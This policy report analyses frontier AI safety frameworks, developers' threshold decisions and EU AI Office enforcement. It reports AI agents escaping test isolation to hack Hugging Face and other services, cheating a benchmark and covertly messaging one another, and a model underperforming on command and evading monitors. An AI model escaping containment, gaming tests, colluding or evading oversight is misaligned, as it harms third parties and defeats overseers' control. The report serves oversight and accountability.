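To compare two Frameworks, a regulator needs to know whether their thresholds mean the same thing. Anterola and colleagues tested this for cyberattacks, using three developers' policies. Google DeepMind's threshold in version 3.0 depends on the outcome: the model must help with high-impact attacks enough to cause additional expected harm "at severe scale". OpenAI's High threshold depends on what the model can do, such as automating a whole attack on a reasonably well-protected target. The researchers think the two thresholds describe roughly the same danger.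 But a model could reach OpenAI's without reaching Google DeepMind's, for example if it could automate attacks but was unlikely to increase the total damage much. OpenAI's Critical threshold has no counterpart in the other two companies' policies.

This comparison lists no cyber threshold for Anthropic because it is based on the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, not its compliance framework, which does cover cyber offence.

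To make thresholds comparable, the researchers propose converting them into expected harm. For each type of attack, they multiply the number of attempts per year (*N*) by the probability that an attempt succeeds (*P*) and the harm from each success (*h*):

*E*[*H*] = *N* × *P* × *h*

They then subtract the harm that would have happened without AI. Suppose criminals make 10,000 attempts a year at some type of attack, 2% succeed, and each success costs the victim $500,000, for an expected harm of $100 million. If a model raises the number of attempts to 12,000 and the success rate to 3%, the expected harm is $180 million, so the model adds $80 million. The researchers also adjust for how the developer releases the model. Access limited to trusted customers counts for less than public access, and open weights can count for more, because users can remove the safeguards.

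The AI Office could use such a conversion to challenge a company's tier, but the inputs are very uncertain. The researchers use an estimate of about $500 billion a year for the world's total cyber damage, with a 90% confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Losses reported to the FBI in 2024 totaled only $16.6 billion. The researchers chose many of the other values themselves and describe them as illustrative. For biological weapons, they concluded that the evidence was too thin to propose a number.

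GovAI's October 2026 report by Bhuvana Sudarshan, Zaheed Kara and others focuses on biological risk under the AI Act. It explains why the AI Office would struggle to rank companies even with every Framework and Model Report, and does not rank them itself.

One reason is that companies can use different baselines. A company might compare novices who use its model with novices who have only a search engine, while a competitor might compare them with novices who use last year's model. Both could report a ten-point improvement, but the two results would mean very different things. Another reason is that companies have mostly evaluated the version of a model that ordinary customers get. Some also run trusted access programmes, which can give vetted researchers a version with fewer restrictions. Tests of the ordinary version provide little evidence of what someone could do after getting into such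 a programme under false pretences.

The report makes nine recommendations. Besides a named response for each threshold and a standard reporting format, its priorities are to:

- evaluate the biological risks of trusted access programmes separately;
- set up monitoring, escalation and incident reporting for biological risk after release;
- report how well safeguards work and how well they withstand attack.

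Reporting on safeguards will be difficult without a common method. In *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, Sudarshan and Righetti (2026) point out that there is no agreed way to judge whether such safeguards work or to compare them across models. For example, if another company reported 90% safe answers under attack, compared with Meta's example figure of 40%, it might have better filters or might have tried weaker attacks.

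GovAI's recommendations would also be useful outside the Code. If a non-signatory such as Meta adopted the standard format, its tests would be much easier to compare with a signatory's.

### Why raters disagree

Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI gave Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%. AI Lab Watch, a website that rates developers' safety practices, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. The Future of Life Institute also ranks Google DeepMind higher. SaferAI counted only explicit commitments in the framework, and Meta's was more explicit than Google DeepMind's about risk modelling and monitoring after release. The other two raters also considered evidence such as safety research and model cards, so a company that does good work but describes it vaguely will do better with them than with SaferAI.

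Raters can disagree even about a single sentence. In version 3.0 of its framework, Google DeepMind wrote that it would "continue to assess whether there are other risk domains" where severe risks might arise. The Future of Life Institute listed this in its table as the company's approach to identifying unknown risks. SaferAI gave no company more than 10% for identifying unknown risks, because none described a process explicitly meant to discover new kinds of risk. The institute also listed Meta's workshops with outside experts under unknown risks, but SaferAI credited Meta for such exercises mostly under monitoring after release, where Meta scored 50%.

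A rater who used the Code itself as the standard would have similar problems. Until the European Commission published its guide to Measure 8.1 in October 2026, anyone scoring companies on that measure had to decide for themselves what counted as a clear allocation of responsibility.

A study's results can depend more on which document it scores than on which criteria it uses. After Anthropic published its compliance framework in December 2025, SaferAI continued to score the Responsible Scaling Policy, which it considered more comprehensive. That was reasonable for a study of what companies promise the public, but the 34% is therefore the score of a document that Anthropic may not use to show compliance with the Code.

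Scores also go out of date. Zhu counted the material changes in each revision, and the figures show how much five of the frameworks have changed since SaferAI scored them:

| Developer | SaferAI's score | Later revisions | Commitments weakened, removed or moved | Strengthened | Added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | Version 3.0, February 2026 | 56 | 4 | 26 |
| Meta | 21% | Version 2, April 2026 | 11 | 13 | 57 |
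| Google DeepMind | 20% | Version 3.1, 2026 | 6 | 10 | 11 |
| Microsoft | 18% | 2026 version | 9 | 4 | 8 |
| xAI | 16% | December 2025 and June 2026 | 25 | 13 | 15 |

Meta would probably score higher today and Anthropic's voluntary policy lower, although some of Anthropic's commitments moved to its compliance document. OpenAI's score of 33% predates its Frontier Governance Framework. According to the Future of Life Institute, SaferAI updated its ratings in July 2026, so the 2025 figures are most useful for finding common weaknesses. The institute's grades are also dated, because Anthropic revised both its documents in July, after the institute stopped collecting evidence.

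Zhu recommends that researchers state which version they scored and score it again after each revision. A revision can improve a framework in one respect and weaken it in another. Stelling and colleagues found that version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework was the only one of the twelve to cover all four risks they looked for: cyber offence, weapons, manipulation and AI research. Yet compared with version 2.0, it merged two cyber thresholds into one, removed some of their quantitative detail, and replaced the names of three internal councils with an "appropriate governance function". The new version was stronger in its coverage of the Code's specified risks but less clear about who was responsible for decisions.

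Total scores also don't show a regulator which criteria a company meets. Two companies could each score 50%, one by fully meeting half the criteria and the other by half meeting all of them. Under the Code, a signatory cannot make up for a missing risk tier for manipulation with an excellent board committee, so the AI Office would need the score for each criterion.

### Where the studies agree

The best-supported finding is that thresholds are too vague. SaferAI's scores, both editions of the index and the comparison of cyber thresholds all provide evidence for it. Revisions often make thresholds vaguer. In the 69 material changes to thresholds and triggers that Zhu traced, companies repeatedly removed figures. Outsiders are also most likely to misjudge a company on its thresholds, because it may keep the exact test scores private, as OpenAI does.

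SaferAI and the institute also agree that independent oversight is weak and that Anthropic and OpenAI have the strongest frameworks. This agreement is less significant than it seems because the institute took its indicators for safety frameworks from SaferAI, which also supplied underlying evidence. The institute's reviewers did all the grading, but they might easily have missed a passage about an internal audit if SaferAI had overlooked it.

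Researchers also broadly agree that leading developers have retreated from promises to pause. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped such pledges, in some cases by making them depend on what competitors do. Stelling and colleagues had already found that Google DeepMind's new framework allowed the company to justify a release by how little risk it added relative to competitors. They also credited Anthropic with explaining at length why it removed its unilateral commitment to pause.

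## Whether developers have acted on their frameworks

A threshold matters only if the developer acts differently when a model reaches it. In 2026, OpenAI announced that its Astra model had met the company's highest threshold for cyber capability, and Anthropic announced that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated research. Both thresholds come from voluntary safety policies, so the cases are only indirect evidence about the Frameworks that signatories give the AI Office.

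### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could carry out cyberattacks. It had tried to isolate them from the internet, but they gained access and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. They also took over part of OpenAI's research infrastructure. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), most of the activity came from a research model that the company never meant to release. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that the models also hacked four other services.

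The agents (copies of the models working on separate tasks) were mostly trying to cheat on the test. It had 898 problems, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved, and agents stuck on these looked for answers elsewhere. They also found a way to leave each other messages. METR, which investigated in August, found that about 1,200 agents had communicated this way and about 700 had joined the attack. Others refused to take part.

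OpenAI missed early warnings. In late May, one of its teams noticed agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet, but the leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not know how significant this activity was. OpenAI repaired the affected system and resumed the tests. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI found the cause three days later through its own security alert.

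OpenAI had foreseen part of this danger in its 2025 Preparedness Framework, which warned that models able to get past isolation and monitoring could undermine OpenAI's control of every other risk. The framework required safeguards against misalignment before any "large-scale internal deployment" of a model at the High cyber threshold. GPT-5.6 Sol, which was involved in the incident, was at that threshold. But it is unclear whether a test counts as a deployment, and OpenAI did not run its monitors on these tests.

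Under the policy, evaluators should also use versions of a model that almost never refuse, because refusals would hide what the model can do. This is sensible for measurement, but it means a developer runs some of its riskiest experiments with the fewest protections. OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. This estimate may be optimistic, since OpenAI used what it learned from the incident to improve how well they catch this kind of behaviour.

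### Astra reaches the Critical threshold

Astra had no part in the break-in. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached Critical, the higher of OpenAI's two cyber thresholds. The company had come to this conclusion the night before.

OpenAI tightened its controls on Astra the same day. It isolated the model's test environments, restricted its access to networks and tools, protected its weights more strongly, and began monitoring all its work as an agent, including during training. It paused any internal work with Astra that did not yet meet the new requirements. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) described the slowdown as a requirement of the Preparedness Framework.

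The framework's wording is stricter. At Critical, OpenAI was to "halt further development" until it had specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. In August, OpenAI slowed Astra's development but did not stop it. OpenAI could defend this by pointing out that it had not yet formally placed Astra at Critical, and that it specified new controls in the same announcement.

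The second defence exposes a weakness in the rule, which lets a developer end the halt by writing the missing standard itself on the day it needs one. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it would update the framework before any of its models reached Critical, but it did not do so in time.

On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models the company intended to release. Its largest planned training run was still on hold. OpenAI also said it would revise its Preparedness Framework because it needed an approach that "builds on and extends beyond" the current one. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), chief executive Sam Altman wrote of the slowdown that "we always said we would take action" if capabilities were outpacing safety.

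OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August and confirmed on 1 September, based on tests and expert assessments, that Astra had reached Critical. Astra had a perfect score on a public benchmark of hacking skill, but its training data might have included some of the answers, so OpenAI built another test from 20 more recent software flaws. Astra did much better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol. In the expert assessments, Astra also found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks.

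OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, 27 days after first announcing that the model might be at Critical.

### The safeguards at release

A Critical model needs safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. OpenAI considered two ways Astra could cause such harm: a criminal could use it, or the model could act on its own without permission.

OpenAI trained Astra to refuse criminals' requests more reliably. In tests where users tried to trick the model into helping with forbidden cyber tasks, it refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Other defences, such as automated filters and closer monitoring of suspicious accounts, have to catch the rest, about one request in twelve. OpenAI initially gave only a small group of testers access to Astra for advanced cybersecurity work.

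OpenAI tested for unauthorised action by simulating conditions like those in July. It gave the models the hardest tasks from the same evaluation and checked whether they attacked the surrounding systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its normal safeguards, did so in 56% of the tests, while Astra did so in none.

This is encouraging, but OpenAI designed the test after the incident and trained Astra with that kind of failure in mind. A model could pass and still misbehave in a way nobody thought to simulate.

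OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) also reports that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor because it has more control over its written reasoning and is less likely to include incriminating information there. When testers told it to underperform without being noticed, it succeeded. It could also sometimes evade OpenAI's monitors when testers asked it to carry out certain acts of sabotage.

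Under the Preparedness Framework, the safeguards for a High or Critical model must withstand any ability to undermine them that testers discover. OpenAI answered that Astra had evaded monitoring mostly when instructed to, and that it was less likely overall than GPT-5.6 Sol to break safety restrictions. It also suggested that the risk of evasion might be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning. This argument is reasonable, but it relies on the model being well aligned, and monitoring is meant to help if it is not.

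### Required and improvised steps

The table compares what OpenAI did with what its 2025 policy required:

| What OpenAI did | Did the policy require it? |
|---|---|
| Added safeguards while still developing Astra | Yes, but OpenAI had not decided in advance which ones |
| Paused work on Astra that did not meet the new controls | In part; the policy called for a halt until OpenAI had specified a Critical standard |
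| Put safeguards against misuse and misalignment in place before release | Yes |
| Limited access to Astra for advanced cyber work | No; the policy lists trusted access as one possible safeguard |
| Paused reinforcement learning for two weeks after the break-in | No |
| Held back its largest training run until 28 August | In part; models that OpenAI expects to reach Critical need extra safeguards during development |
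| Monitored all training and tests that involve tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol | No; at the High level, the policy required misalignment safeguards only for large-scale internal deployment |
| Paused training again in September | No |

The threshold led OpenAI to delay parts of Astra's development and release, and the company probably would not have published its doubts on 7 August without a policy that made "Critical" a meaningful label. But the two-week pause followed the break-in, and no threshold in the policy triggered it.

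OpenAI estimated that the monitoring required extra computing equal to roughly 20% of the computing being monitored. It accepted this overhead without a written requirement, which suggests that a serious incident can change a company's behaviour at least as much as a framework can. For a regulator, it matters more whether the company will keep the safeguards once the incident is no longer news. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* similarly said the bigger test was whether the next framework would make the emergency measures permanent.

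The second pause came less than three weeks after Astra's release. OpenAI stopped training its most advanced models after it disclosed further cases of agents exceeding their instructions. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026, Associated Press) reported that agents had accessed government websites without permission in some of these cases. OpenAI later said the pause lasted from 20 September to 1 October.

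During that pause, OpenAI also delayed a new version, GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the version "didn't quite meet the bar". It had become more persistent at completing tasks, which OpenAI had to weigh against unauthorised behaviour. The delay followed concerns from OpenAI's own researchers, so it is good evidence that the company will hold back a finished model. It is weaker evidence that a written limit caused the delay, since Jain did not say what the bar was or whether OpenAI had set it before the tests.

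### Revising the rules as a model approaches them

OpenAI did not move its top threshold for Astra. It judged the model by the definition of Critical that it had published in April 2025, which has nearly the same wording as the top cyber tier in its EU document. Outsiders may suspect that a developer is about to move the threshold when it rewrites its policy just as a model reaches the top one.

In the days before it released Claude Opus 4, Anthropic excluded insider threats from a security level, which is a clearer example of moving a standard. Anthropic said its view of the risk had changed, while Campos suspected that the standard was too hard to meet in time. Both may be true, and a change so close to a release is hard to judge without the company's internal records. There would have been little reason to suspect the timing if Anthropic had made the change six months earlier.

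OpenAI has good reasons to revise its framework. The 2025 version did not define Critical safeguards, and its rule on internal deployment did not clearly cover tests. The new version may also have to cover the safety documentation for training runs that OpenAI proposed in September. OpenAI called full "safety cases", the evidence-based arguments about risk used in industries such as aviation, an "aspirational north star".

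*OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026), an AI-generated summary in the OECD's AI incident database, records that in August OpenAI also dissolved its Preparedness team, which monitored catastrophic risks, and gave its duties to other groups. The summary gives little detail on how the new arrangement works. Reassigning the duties does not necessarily weaken them, but it makes it harder for outsiders to know who would object if a revised threshold were too lenient.

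### Anthropic's threshold for faster research

Anthropic's threshold is unusual because it can depend on how fast the company's models are improving, not only on what one model can do. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), the company's policy sets two ways to meet the threshold. The first is a model that could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The second is a doubling in the pace of progress, so that models improve as much in one year as they would in two at the baseline pace.

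The pace of model improvement must double, not just the researchers' productivity. If AI lets researchers write code twice as fast but they still have to wait for computing power to run their experiments, models may improve only slightly faster. Automation, as opposed to more staff or computers, must also plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to further acceleration.

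The company's position changed within a few months:

| Date in 2026 | What Anthropic or METR stated |
|---|---|
| August | In its risk report, Anthropic puts the acceleration at less than a factor of 2 |
| 2 November | In a filing for its stock market listing, Anthropic says it "may imminently meet" the threshold |
| 5 November | METR calculates a factor of 1.97 from figures in the unredacted August report |
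| 9 November | Anthropic says its new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, has not met the threshold, but calls this uncertain |
| 10 November | In an amended filing, Anthropic says it has met the threshold |

The statements of 9 and 10 November are compatible because the first concerns a single model, while Anthropic based the second on its overall rate of progress and on "what we expect from future models". The policy allows Anthropic to consider future models, since the threshold applies if it "observe[s] or expect[s]" a doubling.

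It is sensible for the policy to count expectations of faster progress, because benchmark results show it only after the research has happened. Anthropic admitted in its 2 November filing that it had previously failed to notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. A developer that waits for clear proof could therefore apply its safeguards too late.

The disadvantage is that outsiders can hardly check a forecast. In the filing, Anthropic did not specify which future models it meant, how much acceleration it expected from them, or when it expected it. METR had seen forecasts for future models but could not publish them because of Anthropic's redactions. Anthropic said the redactions protected information that could help other developers go faster.

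Even the past figures were open to dispute. A factor of 1.97 is so close to 2 that a small change in the method could put it above 2. METR thought Anthropic had plausibly crossed the threshold by 15 July, but most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not.

### What Anthropic did about it

For this threshold, Anthropic plans to use AI to search its logs of critical development work for worrying behaviour by staff or AI systems. It also plans systematic alignment assessments, ambitious security research and better ways of finding weaknesses in its safeguards.

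*Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that Anthropic completed one of these measures on 6 October, ahead of its January 2027 target. The goal was to have an internal method of breaking its chemical and biological safeguards that works at least as well as the combined efforts of everyone in its bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders to find such weaknesses. Anthropic itself judged whether it had met the goal. But it set the goal in February and completed it a month before declaring the threshold met, so in this case its policy seems to have helped it prepare in time.

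The declaration had little visible effect at first. Anthropic was still "evaluating the implications" on 10 November, and Zinner found no separate announcement on Anthropic's news or policy pages. When Anthropic updated its policy page on 2 December, the July version of the policy was still current.

On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company would delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. He said that no incident had prompted the delay. The announcement came 20 days after the declaration, so the threshold may have played a part, but the measures that Zinner lists from the policy do not include a delay.

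The delay was a change from Anthropic's earlier position. According to Axios, Anthropic said in August, while OpenAI was pausing its training, that it would not need to pause work on its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its risk report. In October, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz concluded from Anthropic's first filing that the company would not slow down on its own, and described using AI to speed up AI research as its core business plan (*Anthropic Files Its S-1*, 2026). The delay shows that Anthropic will accept some disadvantage alone, but the disadvantage may be small. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated in December that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two to three days.

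### METR's reviews of Anthropic's reports

METR's reviews are among the few outside checks on how a developer applies its own policy. In March 2026, METR reviewed an unredacted version of Anthropic's report on the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 could sabotage the company's work. Anthropic then sent METR a revised version, and METR expected the company to publish similar changes. In May, METR reviewed a section on automated research from Anthropic's February risk report, and again expected changes to the public text. These reviews probably made the reports more accurate, but they may not have changed any decision about a model.

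Anthropic's next risk report, in August, was 186 pages long. According to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a post on the forum LessWrong, the report covers misalignment in high-stakes settings, automated research, and chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic raised its rating of the misalignment risk from "very low" to "low".

In October, METR published *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. METR's best guess was that the risk had indeed been low in July. But its main reason was that Anthropic's models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and it gave less credit to the safeguards and alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. After seeing some examples that Anthropic withheld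 from the public, METR also thought that the company's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

METR's reason matters because limited capability is the protection Anthropic is most certain to lose. If good safeguards had kept the risk low, Anthropic could hope to keep it low by applying them to the next model. Three weeks after the review, Anthropic declared that it expected its models to improve at no less than twice the baseline pace. The models' limits may therefore disappear sooner than the company had planned, and it has not yet had to rely on its safeguards alone to prevent a catastrophe.

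METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed the risk from AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally. METR stated that, except where noted, none of the companies had withheld information important to the report's conclusions. The assessment was a voluntary pilot and covered a single month, which ended four months before the Hugging Face incident.

### Whether the companies would have acted anyway

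Judging whether a framework made a difference requires knowing what the company would have done without it. OpenAI's two models allow a rough comparison. The research model behind most of the break-in had run in tests without monitoring. Once OpenAI thought Astra might be at Critical, it monitored all of Astra's work as an agent, even in tests. This suggests that the label led OpenAI to add the monitoring that the research model had lacked.

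But OpenAI made its decision about Astra less than three weeks after it had traced the break-in to its own models, so it would probably have tightened its controls anyway. It also intended to sell Astra, which gave it a commercial reason to be careful. Outsiders cannot separate these causes, and the company's explanation changed slightly. On 18 August, OpenAI gave both the break-in and Astra's abilities as reasons for slowing down, but on 1 September it linked the two-week pause only to the break-in.

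Most of the evidence also comes from the companies, and some of their statements deserve more trust than others. A company has little reason to invent embarrassing details, such as OpenAI's missed warnings or Astra's ability to evade monitors. Anthropic made its threshold statement in a securities filing, where a false claim could have legal consequences. Claims that safeguards are sufficient deserve more caution, because companies use them to justify releases and outsiders have rarely tested them.

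The public cases are probably not typical either. Outsiders learn about a threshold when a company announces that a model has reached it or delays a release. They would not normally hear about a model that stayed just below a threshold because the company chose an easier test, or about a project the company dropped because the safeguards would have cost too much. Missing cases of the first kind would make frameworks look more effective than they are, while missing cases of the second kind would make them look less effective.

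A Framework under the Code should leave better evidence of whether a developer has followed it, because signatories have to record their departures from it. If OpenAI's Framework had included the duty to halt development at the Critical threshold, the company would have had to decide whether slowing Astra's development counted as a halt, and explain its answer to the AI Office.

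## What the AI Office has asked for since August 2026

The AI Office gained the power to enforce the Act's rules for general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. By early December, it had asked companies about their security, outside testing and monitoring, and was assessing the replies. It had not announced a formal investigation, an order or a fine.

### The powers and how they fit together

The Act gives the European Commission, which acts through the AI Office, four main powers over providers:

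| Article | What the Commission can do | Known use by 6 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 91 | Demand documents and information | Requests in August and October |
| 92 | Evaluate a model, itself or through independent experts | None |
| 93 | Require a provider to comply or reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model | None |
| 101 | Fine a provider | None, but the Commission is reportedly preparing proceedings |

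Under Article 91, the Commission can ask for the documents a provider has drawn up under the Act and for any other information it needs to assess compliance. It can therefore ask a provider that never wrote a Framework how it manages risk.

If the answers are not enough, the Commission can evaluate the model under Article 92. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the procedure and took effect on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026). The Commission can request a model's weights and source code, access to the infrastructure that hosts it, and the ability to inspect and change the model's state while it runs. It can ask for every level of access that the provider's own employees have. It can also make the provider switch off logging of the evaluators' activity, so that the provider cannot learn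 the test questions and prepare its next model for them.

With this access, the AI Office could check a Framework's claims directly. If a company wrote that its filters stop nearly all dangerous requests, the AI Office could try to bypass the filters itself and test what the model can do without them.

The Commission can appoint outside experts to run an evaluation, but it must consider any contracts they have had with AI providers over at least the previous 12 months. This could rule out some of the best candidates, since people often learn to test frontier models by working with the companies that build them.

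Article 93 lets the Commission require a provider to reduce a risk if an evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern. The provider can offer commitments instead, and the Commission can make them binding. For example, a provider might promise to monitor all its internal tests. The Commission could enforce that promise directly if it were made binding, whereas the same promise in a Framework is only evidence of how the provider complies.

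The maximum fine is 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The percentage sets the limit for any company with a turnover above €500 million. At a turnover of €40 billion, the limit would be €1.2 billion. The Commission can fine a provider for breaching its duties, giving misleading information, refusing access to a model or ignoring a measure the Commission has required.

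Before it fines a provider, the Commission must open proceedings, send its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply. In urgent cases, it can act before opening proceedings, including by keeping a model off the market, if there is a risk of serious damage and the provider appears at first sight to have broken the Act.

At a press briefing on 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order". He added that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or even recall models in extreme cases. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the Commission had not publicly mentioned a recall in connection with specific incidents before.

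Staffing may limit how often the AI Office can use these powers. Before the powers took effect, Pisonero Hernández reported for the news service Agence Europe that just over 40 of the AI Office's roughly 140 staff worked on AI safety. The chairs of the Code's safety chapter had recommended 100. The AI Office can also draw on a scientific panel of 60 independent experts and on reports from whistleblowers, for whom the European Commission has set up a secure channel.

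### The first requests for information

The AI Office made its first formal requests on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer who represents providers of general-purpose models. He described the Office's approach before August as very cooperative.

The documents were titled "Simple request for information". In EU competition law, a simple request is one the Commission has not yet backed with a formal decision. The AI Office seems to follow a similar sequence. If a company doesn't answer, the Commission can send a new request, and the company risks a fine if it ignores that one too.

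Mätzler concluded from the requests that the AI Office expected providers to have used the first year to check whether their models count as general-purpose and whether they carry systemic risk, draft the necessary documents and appoint a representative. According to Mätzler, it also expected them to have signed the Code or found another way to comply with what its three chapters cover. Providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions on Article 55.

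The Commission's own account comes mainly from Henna Virkkunen, its executive vice-president for technology. She described the requests in an interview for Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, published on 26 August. The safety questions covered three subjects, all of which the Code also deals with:

| Subject | What the Commission wanted to know | Where the Code covers it |
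|---|---|---|
| Security | How companies protect their models and physical infrastructure, and stop people or AI from stealing a model | Commitment 6 |
| Outside evaluation | How much access outside evaluators get, and what companies do with safety recommendations from outside | Appendix 3 |
| Monitoring | How companies monitor the use of a model after its release | Commitment 3 |

Virkkunen did not mention Frameworks in the interview, and it is unclear whether the AI Office asked for one. It would not normally need to ask a signatory, which has to hand over its full Framework anyway. A request would make more sense for a company outside the Code, such as Meta, whose alternative measures the AI Office has to assess. The AI Office could have asked about those measures in its questions on Article 55 without using the word "Framework".

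The three subjects cover how companies protect and test their models, but not the limits companies set. Virkkunen described no questions about risk tiers, safety margins or who can stop a release. The AI Office may have left these out because signatories' Frameworks already cover them. It may also have started with security because the summer's incidents had just made it urgent.

Virkkunen did not name the companies. She told Euractiv that some developers of "the most advanced" models had received the safety questions, but that the Commission had left out others it had been in close contact with. The AI Office may therefore still be interested in a company that received no request. In October she confirmed that Chinese companies had also received requests.

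News reports differ on how many companies the AI Office asked about safety. According to Euractiv, more than 30 received questions about copyright, and fewer received the safety questions. *EU tech chief Virkkunen says AI rules can tackle rogue systems* (2026), a Reuters story published by Dunya News, reports that more than 30 were asked about safety and security, with the copyright questions following later. Euractiv's version is more plausible, because the chairs of the safety chapter expected only 5 to 15 companies to have duties on systemic risk at first. The Reuters story also gives a maximum fine of 7% of turnover, but that maximum applies to breaches of the Act's rules on prohibited practices.

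### The questions to OpenAI and Anthropic

During the summer, models from OpenAI and Anthropic got out of test environments and hacked other organisations. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), citing Euronews, reports that both companies gave the AI Office documents voluntarily, but that the Office judged them insufficient and sent formal requests. Both companies have signed the Code, so the AI Office should already have had their Frameworks, and the voluntary documents were probably about the incidents.

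*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) dates these requests to October. The Commission asked for more information about the breaches, including whether they had affected organisations based in the EU. It may have asked about containment earlier, since Virkkunen told the scientific panel on 9 October that the first requests had covered whether models run in environments they cannot break out of. The panel was holding a special meeting that day on loss-of-control incidents, how well people can monitor models, and AI that improves itself, according to the European Commission.

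On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies and could open them in December or January. In Stanciuc's account of 6 December, a Commission spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent requests for information and was "currently assessing the replies". The Commission could still drop the reported plan if the replies are convincing.

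The reports name only OpenAI and Anthropic, although Google disclosed a similar incident in September. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) describes how a Gemini model got into the systems of three real companies during a cybersecurity test. The model guessed login details and wrongly treated the systems as part of the exercise. If the Commission investigates OpenAI and Anthropic for inadequate containment, it will have to investigate Google as well or explain why its case is different.

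An investigation could compare each Framework with what happened. The public version of OpenAI's Framework applies the company's risk process to internal models that might circumvent oversight, as happened in July. The AI Office could check whether the full version required monitoring of internal tests. If so, OpenAI did not follow its Framework; otherwise, the AI Office could ask why OpenAI considered the Framework adequate without that requirement.

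The break-in happened in July, when OpenAI's duties under Article 55 already applied but the rules on fines did not. OpenAI could argue that the Commission cannot fine it for anything it did before those rules took effect on 2 August. The Commission might answer that a gap in the company's risk assessment was a failure that continued after that date.

### Whether the Act covers models in testing

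OpenAI has a more fundamental defence, which Anthropic shares. Article 2(8) of the Act excludes research, testing and development activity on a model before it goes on the market. The definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models that a company uses for research or prototyping before release. According to Constantin, lawyers argue that the exemption puts the companies' tests outside the AI Office's reach. On this view, if a model hacks someone during a test, the company may have broken other laws, but the AI Act does not apply.

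Legislators had a good reason for the exemption. Without it, a university group or start-up might need to meet a regulator's requirements before it knew whether its model worked. But the exemption also means a company has the fewest duties under the Act while testing a model with its safeguards removed, when an escape could do the most damage.

The Act's exemption covers only activity before a model goes on the market, so it should not protect tests on a model that customers in the EU can already use. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was involved in the July break-in. If it was on the EU market at the time, OpenAI would have trouble describing its tests as research before release. The case may partly depend on which versions of the companies' models are available in the EU, but the Commission declined in September to say which ones are.

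Article 55 also covers risks that stem from a model's development, which would have little effect if the exemption removed everything that happens before release. The two provisions are consistent if the exemption protects a project that never leads to a product, while a company that releases a model is accountable for how it developed it. The Commission's guidelines support this reading because they count a model's lifecycle from the start of its large pre-training run. Virkkunen also told Reuters that the Act covers the whole lifecycle.

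The exemption does not apply to "testing in real world conditions", so the AI Office might argue that a test lost its exemption when the model attacked a real company. The Act's definition weakens this argument. It describes such testing as a temporary trial of an AI system for its intended purpose, which suggests a planned trial with real users, and neither company intended its model to attack outsiders.

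The hardest case is a model that a company never releases. In September, Andrš (2026) argued in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that such models may still fall under the Act and that companies cannot assume they are exempt. The question matters for the July break-in because OpenAI's research model played a part in it. It will matter more as companies use AI to build AI, since a model that designs its successor might do its most consequential work without ever being released.

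Recital 97 of the Act offers some support for this position. It says the duties should not apply to a company's own model if the company uses it for purely internal processes that are not essential for supplying a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. This implies that some internal use does count. For example, if a company used an unreleased model to write most of the code for a chatbot it sells in Europe, and could not maintain the chatbot without it, that use would be hard to call inessential. But a recital only helps to interpret the Act, and the duties apply to models that a provider places on the EU market. It would be very difficult to argue that this wording covers a model that employees in California use only for experiments.

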